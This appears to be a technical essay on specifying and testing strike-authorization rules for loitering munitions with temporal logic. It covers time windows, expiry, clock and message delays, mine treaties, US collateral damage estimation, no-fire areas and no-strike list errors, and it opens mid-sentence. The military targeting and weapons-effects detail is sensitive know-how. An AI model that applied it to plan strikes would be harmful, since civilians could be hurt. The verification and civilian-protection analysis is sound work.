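always (commitment → just before it, (no commitment since approval))

It is easy to get a time limit backwards. In the same paper's stop-sign example, the English rule requires that a moving car has identified no stop sign in the last 0.3 seconds. The formula printed with it instead forbids a car from moving continuously for more than 0.3 seconds after identifying a sign. A car still moving 0.1 seconds after spotting a sign breaks the English rule but not the formula, while one that has kept moving for two seconds breaks the formula but not the English rule. The formula is surely the intended rule, since no car can stop instantly. In a strike order, the same mistake would turn "only within 30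 minutes of approval" into "only after 30 minutes".

### What must happen after expiry

An order may also state what the munition has to do once its permission ends, such as fly home, land or disarm itself. If the tester counts all of these as "harmless", one formula covers them:

always (expiry → eventually[0, 300 s] always[0, 600 s] harmless)

Within 300 seconds after expiry, the munition must become harmless and then stay harmless for 10 minutes. Without the inner *always*, a munition that disarmed for one second and then rearmed would pass. Expiry is the moment when the permission changes from true to false, and Yamaguchi and colleagues provide an operator, *fall*, that detects this change. A withdrawal also ends the permission, so it triggers the same requirement.

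The tester has to check the disposal formula together with the ban on late strikes. A munition that attacks a truck 100 seconds after expiry satisfies the disposal formula, because it destroys itself in the attack and is harmless from then on.

The ban is a safety property, which means that a violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later, so the simulation can stop there. Disposal is a response property, because the munition must respond to one event by producing another. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe this as a pattern of request and response in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. Without a deadline, no finite record could show a violation, because the munition might still disarm after the record ends. With a fixed deadline, disposal becomes a bounded-response property, which Bensalem and colleagues point out is formally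 a safety property as well. A violation can then be detected as soon as the deadline passes without disposal.

The two formulas still need different parts of the trace. Checking the ban requires up to 30 minutes of past data. If a simulation starts when the munition enters its operating area, and the approval came before launch, the record contains no approval and every strike looks unauthorized. The tester can prevent this by starting the record with the approval's age filled in. Checking disposal requires future data. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculate how far ahead a formula reaches by adding up its nested deadlines, which here gives 300 + 600 = 900 seconds. If the permission ends at 1,800 s, the simulation has to run to 2,700 s.

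Formulas about the future cause no trouble in testing, because a program that checks a finished log can read it forwards, backwards or several times over (Schirmer 2025, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*). A program that runs during the flight has to wait for later data. RTAMT handles this by rewriting a formula about the future as one about the past. For example, "if a request comes, a grant follows within 5 steps" becomes "if a request came exactly 5 steps ago, a grant came at some point in the last 5 steps". For the disposal rule, this gives a correct verdict 15 minutes after expiry, which is fine for a test report but too late to correct the munition.

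RTAMT also lets the tester label some signals as inputs, such as the commander's messages, and others as outputs, such as the munition's actions. If no input triggers a rule during a flight, the output score is infinite, which shows that the flight did not test the rule. The labels also change how failures are scored. In one of the paper's examples, a request comes and the response falls short. The ordinary score is −1, because the smallest change that would make the formula true is to weaken the request slightly. With the request held fixed, the score is −2, which is the actual shortfall in the response. A weapon tester wants the second score, because a withdrawal signal that barely triggered the rule should not make the munition's failure look smaller.

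### Commitment or impact

In the invented example, the munition is authorized for 1,800 seconds. Suppose it commits to its dive at 1,790 seconds and hits the ground at 1,815 seconds.

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Commit before expiry | always (commitment → clock at most 1,800 s) | +10 s |
| Hit before expiry | always (impact → clock at most 1,800 s) | −15 s |

The same strike can be lawful or unlawful under the order, depending only on which event must fall within the window. The Pentagon's clause on completing engagements within a timeframe supports using impact as that event.

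A tester who knows how long the dive can last can turn the impact rule into a commitment rule. If the dive takes at most 25 seconds, a munition that commits by 1,775 s will hit by 1,800 s. The adjustment is larger for a glide bomb. One that covers 60 km at an average of 250 m/s is in the air for four minutes, so a pilot with a ten-minute window could release it only in the first six minutes.

Which event the formula should time depends on why the window closes. If friendly troops will enter the area at 06:30, an explosion at 06:30:15 may kill them, so the impact rule is the one to test. If the window only reflects how quickly the commander's information goes out of date, the time of the decision matters more, and a late impact is less troubling if the dive began in time.

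It is better to check for withdrawn permission at commitment than at impact. If the commander withdraws permission at 1,800 s, in the middle of the dive, a formula that requires "no withdrawal since approval" at impact will fail even though nothing could have stopped the munition by then, so the test would measure the commander's timing. Some munitions can abort a dive, so they commit later. If the munition in the example could abort until 3 seconds before impact, it would commit at 1,812 s and also break the commitment rule by 12 seconds.

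### How far events could slip

Ordinary robustness measures changes in value but not shifts in time, and *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this gap as the reason for a second measure, time robustness. Time robustness is the largest amount by which events could move earlier or later before the verdict changes. The ordinary robustness scores of +10 and −15 seconds above are in seconds only because the trace contains a clock reading that the formula can compare.

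*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) defines two versions of temporal robustness, one in which all signals shift in time by the same amount and one in which each signal shifts separately. In its example, two waves must stay within a distance of 1 of each other during a set interval. The rule still holds when both waves shift together by up to 12 time steps, but when they shift separately it holds only for shifts of up to 3.

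The difference matters for authorizations. Under a window fixed by the clock, the flight that commits at 1,790 seconds can slip by 10 seconds as a whole. Under a rule that counts from the approval, moving the approval and the commitment together leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the common shift is unlimited and overstates how safe the flight is. If the approval moves 5 seconds earlier and the commitment 5 seconds later, the gap reaches 1,800 seconds and the margin is gone. The time robustness under separate shifts is therefore 5 seconds, which is the figure to report when two different clocks stamp the two events.

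Checking shifts takes more computation when events move separately. To check shifts of up to 30 seconds either way in one-second steps, a program needs at most 61 copies of the trace if everything moves together. If an approval, a withdrawal and a commitment move separately, it needs up to 61 × 61 × 61, or 226,981.

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, describe a method that takes less computation. They score each basic condition by how long it keeps its current truth value, then combine the scores with the usual minimum and maximum rules. They prove that a positive result means the flight satisfies the formula and a negative result means it doesn't. A zero is inconclusive, and brief events produce zeros. In the late strike, "no impact" is false for only one row of the trace, so it scores 0. "Still authorized" is false and stays false,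 so it scores below 0. An *if* is satisfied when either its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so its score is the larger of the two. The result is therefore 0, even though the strike was 15 seconds late. For strikes, it is better to compare clock readings or to shift the trace directly.

### Clock error, message delay and sampling

Rodionova and colleagues cite badly synchronized clocks as a reason systems miss deadlines. Schirmer notes that a monitor on board the aircraft uses the aircraft's clock, while one running elsewhere takes more effort to synchronize. Lindemann and colleagues prove that if every event shifts by some amount, the time robustness under common shifts falls by no more than that amount. Suppose the command post's clock and the munition's clock differ by 4 seconds. Under the fixed window, the commitment score of +10 seconds would fall to no less than +6, and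 the impact, which was 15 seconds late, would still be late. Only scores closer to zero than the possible clock error need further checking.

Clock drift is rarely a problem, since a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million loses only 0.036 seconds in half an hour. A wrong setting is more dangerous, because a munition that takes its time from satellites can receive a false time along with a false position. A munition can avoid this by counting seconds from the approval on its own quartz clock.

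Counting from receipt creates another error. If the commander sends an approval at 0 s and it arrives at 6 s, the 30-minute window ends at 1,800 s for the commander but at 1,806 s for the munition, both measured on the commander's clock. A commitment at 1,803 s would then pass on board and fail at the command post. Including the sending time in the message would fix this only if the two clocks agree, which again requires a shared time signal. A tester should run the formula on both clocks and look at the flights where the verdicts differ.

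Delay is more serious for withdrawals. Suppose the commander withdraws permission at 1,000 s, the message takes 12 seconds to arrive, and the munition commits at 1,005 s. The strike was authorized if the withdrawal takes effect on arrival, but not if it takes effect when sent, even though no weapon could have responded to a message it had not received. The tester can forbid any commitment more than 15 seconds after a withdrawal is sent, and test separately whether the radio link delivers within 15 seconds.

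If jamming blocks the withdrawal, the munition keeps its permission until the permission expires. A commander can reduce this risk with short approvals that need constant renewal. If each approval lasts two minutes and the command post renews it every minute, a munition that loses contact can strike for two more minutes at most. The formula is the same with 2 in place of 30. But short approvals also let an enemy with a jammer disarm the weapon at will, so the length of the approval depends on how the commander weighs a strike that nobody can call off against a mission that fails.

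Gaps between readings can hide a border crossing, and they also make the time of a strike uncertain. With one row per second, a commitment at 1,800.4 s is recorded in the row for 1,800 or the row for 1,801, and the verdict depends on the rounding. Faster sampling reduces this error. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor for a German research helicopter whose sensors were polled up to 100 times a second, which would cut the rounding error to 0.01 seconds. Checks that ran at fixed intervals had a further short delay, because the monitor could report a result only when the next event arrived. For messages and strikes, it is better to log each event with its own time stamp. RTAMT's continuous-time version accepts such records, since it reads pairs of times and values and allows changes at any moment.

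### Two treaties on weapons that expire

Governments wrote deadlines for weapons into law long before anyone wrote temporal logic. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless their makers built them to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The first rule is a bounded response:

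always (loss of control → eventually[0, 1 hour] always harmless)

The time limit for drifting mines starts when control ends, which makes it a close precedent for a rule that a loitering munition must disarm after losing its radio link. The rule does not define when a person "ceases to control" a drifting mine, so a tester today would have to choose a moment. States without suitable mines also promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Because that promise has no deadline, no finite record could show that a state had broken it.

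The convention applied only if every state at war was a party to it. According to the abstract of the law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, although the article concludes that it influenced customary law. The convention is useful here as an early model of how to write an expiry rule.

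The land mine rules are more exact. The amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps and Other Devices* (1996) is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and the UN's status page lists 106 parties to the protocol. Under it, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, or that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas, must have a mechanism that destroys them and a backup that deactivates them, for example when a battery runs out.

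| Weapon | Clock starts when | Required result | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored sea mine (1907) | the layer loses control | harmless within 1 hour | none stated |
| Anchored sea mine (1907) | the mooring breaks | harmless at once | none stated |
| Anti-personnel mine (1996) | the mine is in place | self-destructs within 30 days | 10% |
| The same mine with its backup (1996) | the mine is in place | no longer works at 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

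If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, a design that just meets the limits leaves 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves after 30 days and 10 that still work after 120. If one mine in ten never self-destructs, the backup may fail in only one in a hundred of those, so it has to be much more reliable than the main mechanism. The protocol also requires armies to record when they scatter mines and how long the self-destruction period lasts, which a tester would need to know to check the deadline.

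The protocol let states put off meeting its deadlines for older mines for up to nine years after it entered into force in December 1998, and China and Belarus both declared that they would.

Because the treaty permits some mines to fail, testing one mine cannot show whether a design complies. A mine still live on day 31 breaks a strict rule that every mine must destroy itself within 30 days, but it is consistent with a 10% limit on failures. A mine that explodes on day 12 doesn't prove compliance either, because half of that design's mines might fail. The formula determines whether each mine passes, and the treaty limits the share that may fail. Tumova and colleagues describe logics for this kind of requirement, in which formulas are evaluated over a tree of possible runs with probabilities attached, instead of a single sequence.

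A tester can run many independent trials and count the failures. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of trials fail, 29 trials are enough if none of them fails. Showing the same for 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The 29-trial test often rejects acceptable designs. A design with a true failure rate of 5%, well within the 10% limit, would get through it without a failure only about 23% of the time. A test that allows some failures can pass more of these designs, but it needs more trials.

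A commander could set the same kind of limit for a loitering munition, for example that at most 1 in 1,000 may still be armed five minutes after its authorization expires. Simulating 3,000 flights takes little computing time. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to draw wind, delays and component faults at random from a stated model. A falsification search can't provide that rate, because it steers toward failures and will find far more of them than ordinary flights would produce. One failed run from the search is still enough to refute a rule that allows no exceptions.

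## The view that the weapon's effects, not its position, must stay outside

A formula about position treats a weapon as a point, but a warhead's blast and fragments can kill people well away from the point of impact. In the invented example, the strike 35 m from the clinic broke none of the munition's limits, but it could still have killed a patient on the clinic's steps. US targeting doctrine instead requires the area where the explosion is likely to hurt people to stay clear of the clinic.

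The fullest public account of how American planners draw that area is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for the analysts who estimate civilian harm before a strike. A version dated April 2018, listed in a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2021), replaced it, and a 2021 version replaced that one. The trade publication Defense Daily describes the 2018 text as classified. The 2015 text is a good guide to the method, but the details may have changed.

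### The radius and the hazard area

The collateral effects radius is the distance at which the risk from a warhead drops to a level the military has decided to accept, with an allowance for the weapon missing its aimpoint. The collateral hazard area is the ground inside that radius, measured from the aimpoint or outward from the edge of the target's outline.

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they look for civilian or protected objects inside the hazard area. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the strike can go ahead under that level's restrictions. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and they move to the next level, which uses more detail about the weapon and its surroundings. Level 1 uses a single radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory, while level 3 uses radii for particular warheads. At level 5, analysts estimate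 how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

At the first three levels, the accepted probability of serious wounds is below 10% for a person standing unprotected in a summer-weight uniform on open rolling ground.

The real radii are in password-protected tables on a secret network, so the example needs an invented one. Suppose the munition's radius is 60 m. The simplest way to put its effects into a formula is a fixed buffer around the site:

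always (impact → distance from impact to clinic at least 60 m)

The score is the signed distance minus the radius, 35 − 60 = −25, so the strike that passed by 35 m now fails by 25 m. The buffer adds one subtraction to the computation for each simulated strike.

A score of −25 m corresponds to a "high" estimate, which means that an analyst has to look more closely or a more senior commander has to decide, not that the strike is unlawful.

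Planners usually know the aimpoint when they draw the radius, but a loitering munition that finds its own target has no aimpoint at launch. For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow analysts to draw the radius around the civilian objects along the target's likely route instead. The two methods are equivalent, because a clinic is within 60 m of the aimpoint exactly when the aimpoint is within 60 m of the clinic. The second method suits autonomous weapons because a commander can draw the buffers before anyone knows where the munition will strike.

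Different sites may need different buffers. The nearest building usually determines the estimate, but analysts may have to consider the weakest building when construction varies. For example, a mud-brick school with a 90 m effects radius that stands 70 m from the impact has a margin of −20 m, while a concrete clinic with a 40 m radius that stands 50 m away has a margin of +10 m. The school is in more danger although it is farther away. If every site were given the same radius, the clinic would wrongly appear to be in more danger.

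### No-fire areas and borders

The no-fire area is the zone in US doctrine closest to a protected polygon on a map. *Joint Fire Support* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) gives its purpose as "to prohibit joint fires or their effects into an area", so a shell that lands outside the area but sends fragments into it breaks the rule. Several other measures in the manual also cover effects, including the line that keeps two converging friendly forces from hitting each other. Even smoke and illumination normally require coordination if they affect a neighbouring unit.

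The rule against fires in a no-fire area has two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area can approve a particular mission. A commander whose force comes under attack from inside the area can also fire back, with the minimum force needed to defend it. A tester can write:

always (impact → (effects outside the area or mission approved or self-defence))

Self-defence is harder to record in a trace than an approval because it depends on a commander's judgment that the force needs immediate protection. A cautious tester leaves that exception out for a weapon that selects its own targets.

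Commercial training software already checks for effects. In SimCentric's simulator for artillery and other fires, a no-fire zone has a perimeter, a floor, a ceiling and an activation time, according to *Adding Battlespace Management Zones*. *Settings* explains that the violation log checks whether a projectile's path or blast radius crosses the zone's walls, so a round that bursts outside the zone but causes damage inside it is a violation.

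A tester who receives a no-fire area needs to know whether its boundary follows the building's walls or includes a margin. Suppose the planner drew the boundary 60 m outside a clinic's walls. If the tester then requires the weapon's 60 m effects radius to stay outside that boundary, impacts must stay 120 m from the clinic, twice the distance the planner intended.

Borders get a looser rule. In the 2015 instruction, a border without a fence, wall or other infrastructure isn't a no-strike entity. If a target is so close to the border that planners can't keep the weapon's effects from crossing it, the target becomes a "sensitive target" and needs approval through a special review. Under the process in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing, that approval had to come from the President or the Secretary of Defense. As a formula:

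always (commitment → (aimpoint at least 60 m from the border or higher approval received))

Suppose the munition finds a truck 40 m west of the border. The border formula tests only position, so it passes with a 40 m margin, but the hazard area extends 20 m into the neighbouring country. A munition without an operator can't wait for the President's approval, so the simplest solution is to move the east edge of the operating area 60 m west. This removes 0.6 square kilometres from the area's 200.

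### Counting the delivery error twice

The doctrinal radius is measured from the aimpoint, but the buffer formula for the clinic uses distance from the point of impact. This matters because the radius already includes an allowance for missing.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff combine delivery error, which is how far the weapon lands from its aimpoint, with target location error, which is how far the target's recorded position is from its true one. Each is expressed as the radius of a circle that contains 90% of cases, and the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a delivery error of 12 m and a target location error of 9 m, the total is √(144 + 81) = 15 m. If the warhead's effects reach 45 m and planners add the total error to that distance, the collateral effects radius is 60 m.

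A simulated impact already includes the miss, because the simulator has pushed the munition off course with wind and a wrong position. Comparing that impact with the full 60 m counts the 15 m again. The tester can avoid this with two formulas:

always (commitment → distance from aimpoint to clinic at least 60 m)

always (impact → distance from impact to clinic at least 45 m)

The aimpoint formula tests whether the decision to strike was acceptable, and the impact formula tests what happened on the ground. Three strikes show how the results differ.

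| Aimpoint to clinic | Impact to clinic | Aimpoint formula (60 m) | Impact formula (45 m) | Impact against 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 50 m | +2 m | +5 m | −10 m |
| 62 m | 42 m | +2 m | −3 m | −18 m |
| 50 m | 35 m | −10 m | −10 m | −25 m |

In the top row, a 12 m miss is within the allowance and the effects stop short of the clinic, but the formula that counts the error twice gives a violation. A search program using that formula will return many such strikes, because it only has to add drift that the radius already allows for. In the middle row, the decision was sound but the 20 m miss was larger than the allowance. The bottom row is the strike from the invented example, with an assumed aimpoint 50 m from the clinic. It is still a violation, but by 10 m instead of 25 m.

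### Who sets the radius

Testing can show how the chance of injury falls with distance, but it can't show how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the munition has a 10% chance of seriously wounding a standing person at 45 m, and the expected number of harmful hits on that person falls with the square of the distance. The radius of effects then depends on the risk that the military accepts:

| Accepted chance of a serious wound | Radius of effects |
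|---|---|
| 50% | 18 m |
| 10% | 45 m |
| 5% | 64 m |
| 1% | 146 m |

The warhead is the same in every row. A government that wanted a 1% risk instead of 10% would more than triple the radius without learning anything new about the weapon. Air slows fragments, so real radii would grow less quickly at the low-risk end.

The threshold also applies to each person separately. If 20 people are waiting outside a clinic at the distance where each has an independent 10% chance of a serious wound, the chance that at least one is seriously wounded is 88%. The radius would be the same if there were only one guard at the gate. The number of people matters at level 5, where the Joint Staff briefing bases the casualty estimate on the affected area, the estimated population density and a casualty factor.

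Other choices in the method also change the radius. At level 4, planners assume that civilians have taken cover indoors, and the threshold becomes less than 1% structural damage from blast to the buildings. For canals raised above the surrounding ground, analysts may use half of the level 4 radius. The published tables are based on rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. A tester who receives a radius should ask which threshold, posture and terrain it is based on. The tester can then vary the radius in the search, for example from 45 to 60 m.

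### A footprint that turns with the attack

A circle only roughly represents a weapon's effects. Weapon tests showed that most lethal effects occur in the half of the circle ahead of the warhead. Planners may therefore recommend an attack heading for a guided weapon, with a window of at least 30 degrees, so that the more lethal half faces away from civilians.

To include this in a test, the tester replaces the circle with a shape that turns with the munition:

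always (impact → footprint, turned to the attack heading, outside the clinic)

Suppose a munition's effects reach 45 m ahead of the impact and 25 m behind it. In the invented example, a munition flying east passes over the clinic and lands 35 m beyond its east wall. The clinic is behind the impact, so the effects stop 10 m short of the wall and the score is +10 m. If the munition flies west and lands on the same spot, the clinic is ahead of the impact, so the effects reach 10 m past the wall and the score is −10 m. A fixed circle around the impact gives both strikes the same score.

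Checking the weapon's effects instead of its position takes little extra work. The trace must record the heading at impact, and the program must compute the distance between two shapes instead of between a point and a shape.

The footprint still divides the ground into safe and unsafe parts, and some fragments fly backwards beyond 25 m. The footprint also depends on the dive angle. A munition that comes straight down has no forward direction on the ground, so its footprint should be close to a circle.

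The two half-circles can also make the score drop suddenly. When the clinic is almost exactly to one side of the munition, a one-degree turn can change the reach toward the clinic from 25 m to 45 m. A search program that relies on gradual changes in the score may never find that drop. A shape that narrows smoothly from front to back avoids the problem.

The search can also find failures caused by heading. A crosswind or late correction can turn the munition during its dive, so it lands in the right place but faces the wrong way. Neither a position formula nor a fixed buffer can detect this.

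### Sampled fragment paths

The tester can instead simulate the explosion itself. The program gives each fragment a direction, a speed and a weight, then follows it until it hits something. The formula is:

always (every fragment outside the clinic's outline or above its roof)

Simulating one strike with 5,000 fragments and 200 time steps for each takes a million steps. Ten thousand simulated flights take 10 billion, which is feasible on one computer but far more than the single distance calculation required for a buffer. Measured data on how a particular warhead breaks up may be harder to get.

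This method handles obstacles well because a wall between the impact and the clinic stops the simulated fragments that hit it. But the model has to be accurate and include the wall. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that common line-of-sight tools may not accurately reproduce the effects of weapons and fuzes, so an official technical group accredits the tools that analysts use for shielding.

The result also depends on how many fragments the program samples. If each fragment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the clinic, a simulation with 100 fragments has about a 90% chance of showing none reaching it, while one with 5,000 fragments has a more than 99% chance of showing at least one. A formula that forbids any fragment from entering will therefore tend to pass with a small sample and fail with a large one. It also doesn't distinguish a fragment that chips the clinic's plaster from one that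 kills a nurse. To separate the two, the tester can count only the fragments that have enough energy to wound someone and reach places where people may be standing.

Collapsing structures and debris, rather than weapon fragments, cause most deaths and injuries inside buildings. According to the 2015 instruction, nobody had characterized the effects of debris thrown by blast, even though operations had shown it to be a significant hazard. A simulation that models fragments but not collapse will make a strike beside an occupied building look safer than it is.

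### A limit on the probability of harm

The doctrinal threshold is a probability, so a tester can write it directly into a formula:

always (impact → probability of a serious wound at the clinic below 10%)

Under the invented curve that gave the radii in the table, a person at the clinic's wall, 35 m from the impact, has a 16% chance of a serious wound, so the score is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. At 50 m, the chance is 8% and the score is +0.02.

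Checking a strike takes little computation if the curve already exists. If it doesn't, the program has to simulate the explosion many times to estimate one probability.

The score barely changes with distance far from the clinic, so it gives a search little guidance there. Strikes at 400 m and 800 m both score very close to +0.10 because the probability is almost zero at both distances. The tester can fix this by searching on distance first and applying the probability formula only to nearby strikes, or by scoring the logarithm of the probability.

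This formula takes the impact as given and asks how dangerous it was. A commander may care more about the risk over the whole mission, which includes the chance that the munition lands near the clinic at all:

probability, over all flights, that the strike seriously wounds someone at the clinic at most 1 in 10,000

By the same arithmetic as for self-destructing mines, a tester needs about 30,000 random flights with no such injury to show this with 95% confidence. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities assigned to wind, faults and jamming.

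### Do buffers forbid lawful strikes?

An enemy mortar crew may set up 40 m from a clinic that was evacuated a week ago. The law of war allows a strike on the mortar if the commander expects no excessive civilian harm, but a 60 m buffer around the clinic forbids it. An enemy who learned about the buffer could use it for protection.

The amount of ground lost depends on the terrain. The example clinic and a 60 m buffer around it cover about 2.6 hectares. Two hundred such sites with no overlap would take up about 5 of the area's 200 square kilometres. The loss is much larger in a town, because the Joint Staff briefing counts ordinary housing and buildings of unknown function among the civilian objects that planners must consider. If houses stand less than 120 m apart, no point between them is 60 m from both.

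American doctrine treats the hazard area as a reason for review rather than a ban. A high estimate leads to more analysis, then to a casualty estimate and a judgment about whether the expected harm is excessive. The French armed forces' joint centre for doctrine, CICDE (2014), similarly presents collateral damage estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than as a restrictive framework.

That answer works when someone is available to review the strike. A tester can include the review by adding "or approval received" to the buffer formula, as in the border rule. A munition that has lost its radio link can't get approval, so it must not attack the mortar crew. Some commanders will accept that. Others may prefer a smaller buffer around buildings they believe are empty, which is safe only if their information is correct.

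### Fuzes and shielding

Another objection is that no single radius fits a weapon whose effects depend on how and where it explodes. With a delay fuze, a warhead bursts underground or inside the target building, and the soil or walls absorb most of its fragments, though a buried explosion still throws dangerous soil and debris from the crater. A proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead in the air, reduces the blast on buildings but increases the risk to people in the open.

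The tester can record each explosion's type in the trace and choose the effects radius to match. Suppose the effects reach 45 m when the munition bursts on the surface and 20 m when it bursts below ground. The strike 35 m from the clinic then scores −10 m for the surface burst and +15 m for the underground one.

The radius should depend on how the fuze behaved, because a delay fuze can fail and go off on contact. A formula that uses the planned setting would score that strike as safe by 15 m. If the search includes fuze faults among its disturbances, it can find a flight where a small miss and a fuze fault occur together.

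Testers should be more cautious about shielding, because a wall in an old satellite image may have fallen since. A tester who isn't sure the wall is still there should leave it out, which can only lower the score, or run the search with and without it.

### Weapons that work as designed

The estimates assume that a weapon and its guidance work as designed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave out malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and changes of tactics by the operator. They also leave out passing cars and pedestrians, and secondary explosions of other material at the target.

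A failure search drops this assumption because it looks for what happens when the satellite signal is false or a fin jams. If a munition with a jammed fin lands 400 m from its aimpoint and 10 m from a clinic, the strike satisfies the aimpoint formula but violates the impact formula by 35 m. A search for malfunctions therefore needs the impact formula.

Malfunctions also endanger sites that the doctrinal estimate leaves out. Suppose 2% of munitions lose guidance and come down at random within 1 km of their aimpoint. A clinic 800 m from the aimpoint is far outside any hazard area, so the estimate for it is low at every level. If the weapon's effects reach 45 m, about 1 munition in 9,000 would still land close enough to endanger the clinic.

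Secondary explosions can do more damage than the weapon itself. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in West Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on its second floor. Defense Daily, citing Pentagon documents, reported that the bomb had a delayed fuze and killed the snipers, but also set off explosives that ISIS had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. The strike is weak evidence about the accuracy of the radii, because planners had not made even an informal estimate just before it, but it shows that a bomb can hit where its crew aimed it and still do damage far beyond its own radius. A tester can represent this by adding hidden explosives to some simulated targets, although the number to add would be a guess.

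It is unclear how well the estimates predict real harm. The Joint Staff briefing describes a method based on physics-based computer models, weapon tests and direct combat observations. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, found that nobody had calibrated the formal process against the results of real strikes. Both can be true, because testing a warhead on a range doesn't show whether analysts predict casualties correctly in a city. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on structures systematically caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. The study also found that the method might overestimate harm in some cases. A tester who uses doctrinal radii faces this uncertainty with any of the four ways of writing the formula.

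### Danger zones on training ranges

Training ranges take a stricter approach to the same problem. A weapon danger zone is the space a range keeps clear when an aircraft releases a weapon, and a surface danger zone is the equivalent for weapons fired from the ground. Range staff draw these zones to contain ricochets and stray rounds as well as the expected fragments, so the zones cover some of the failures that collateral damage estimates leave out.

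The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that their method doesn't apply to live-fire training, because it allows more risk than is acceptable in training. The joint U.S. Army and Marine Corps range rules, in turn, are only advisory for deployed units in combat. The same bomb can therefore have a larger protected area around it in Nevada than in a war zone, where the people nearby haven't agreed to be there.

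Range rules also treat the edge of a base somewhat the way targeting doctrine treats a border. When a Marine Corps danger zone extends past the edge of a base and departs from the standard rules, a U.S. Army safety pamphlet requires a training command to validate the exception with a probabilistic software tool.

Danger zones are a better model than hazard areas for a search that includes malfunctions, but they are hard to apply to a loitering munition. A bomb that loses guidance falls within a fairly predictable distance, while the loitering munition could come down anywhere within 50 km of its launcher. A zone of that size would include the clinic and a large part of the neighbouring country, so a commander who applied it strictly could launch only if an onboard mechanism reliably ended the flight before the munition reached either one.

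## The view that the map and the list are the weak point

So far, every formula about the clinic has used the outline on the command's map. If that outline is wrong, a munition can satisfy all the formulas and still land on the clinic. On this view, a tester gains little by computing distances to the centimetre, because the stored data is often wrong and the geometry seldom is. Support for this view comes mainly from investigations of strikes that hit protected buildings and from the US military's rules for keeping its no-strike lists correct.

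### How the US military builds a no-strike list

Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since replaced, each regional commander keeps the no-strike list for their region, and a single coordinator should manage it. The entries are in the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's central store of records on foreign facilities.

Intelligence agencies, military units, allies and civilian departments can all nominate sites for the no-strike list, and commands can expect some of the information to arrive by phone, fax, email or personal visit. A good nomination gives the site's name, coordinates and perimeter, and if possible the number of people there and their working hours. Commands should also encourage the agencies that supply the data to send the outline as a polygon and to estimate how long the occupants will stay, since a field clinic in a rented house, for example,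 may be gone in three months. But the rules for removing a site depend on military use, not on that estimate, so a tester shouldn't let the clinic's protection lapse when the period ends.

Protected facilities fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons and dams. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, power stations and food stores. Analysts can produce a first draft of the list by searching the database for category codes, such as those beginning with 496 for civilian schools. A school recorded under a military code will not appear in that search, even if its coordinates are accurate.

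The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises checks of nominations to the no-strike list. Its analysts look for known kinds of error: a site recorded at the centre of its city, two identification numbers for one building, a name that belongs to another number, or a wrong category code. A command may add an unverified site at once if the site is in danger. Analysts must also compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes.

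The regional commander approves the no-strike list and has to send it to every level of command. Most units read it from the database. Units without a connection get it by web posting, email or military message. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that delays in passing on changes raise the risk of unintended damage.

A site can also lose its protection, for example when fighters store weapons in a school. The command then adds a second, hostile category code to the record, moves the site from the no-strike list to the target list, and records the time and the reason. Troops under fire from the building can skip these steps, as can a commander with confirmed intelligence and no time to wait. If after 12 months the building shows no sign of returning to its old use, the command should work to have the protected entry deleted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews in the meantime,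 but if a school reopened in month 14, someone would have to notice and nominate it again.

Before an attack, staff must check the target against the latest list. A loitering munition without a radio link has only the list it carried at launch. If staff load the list at 10:00, a clinic moves into an empty warehouse at 10:05, and the munition strikes at 10:30, no check on board could have shown the clinic.

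There is also a guideline on the age of pictures. Commands should make sure that the imagery behind a collateral damage estimate is no more than 90 days old, and the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change near the target. A tester can write it as a formula:

always (commitment → age of imagery at most 90 days)

According to a footnote, the guideline sets no standard for refreshing the database. An analyst can therefore meet the guideline by comparing last week's photograph with a fifteen-year-old label.

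### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In early March, Reuters reported that US military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted this finding.

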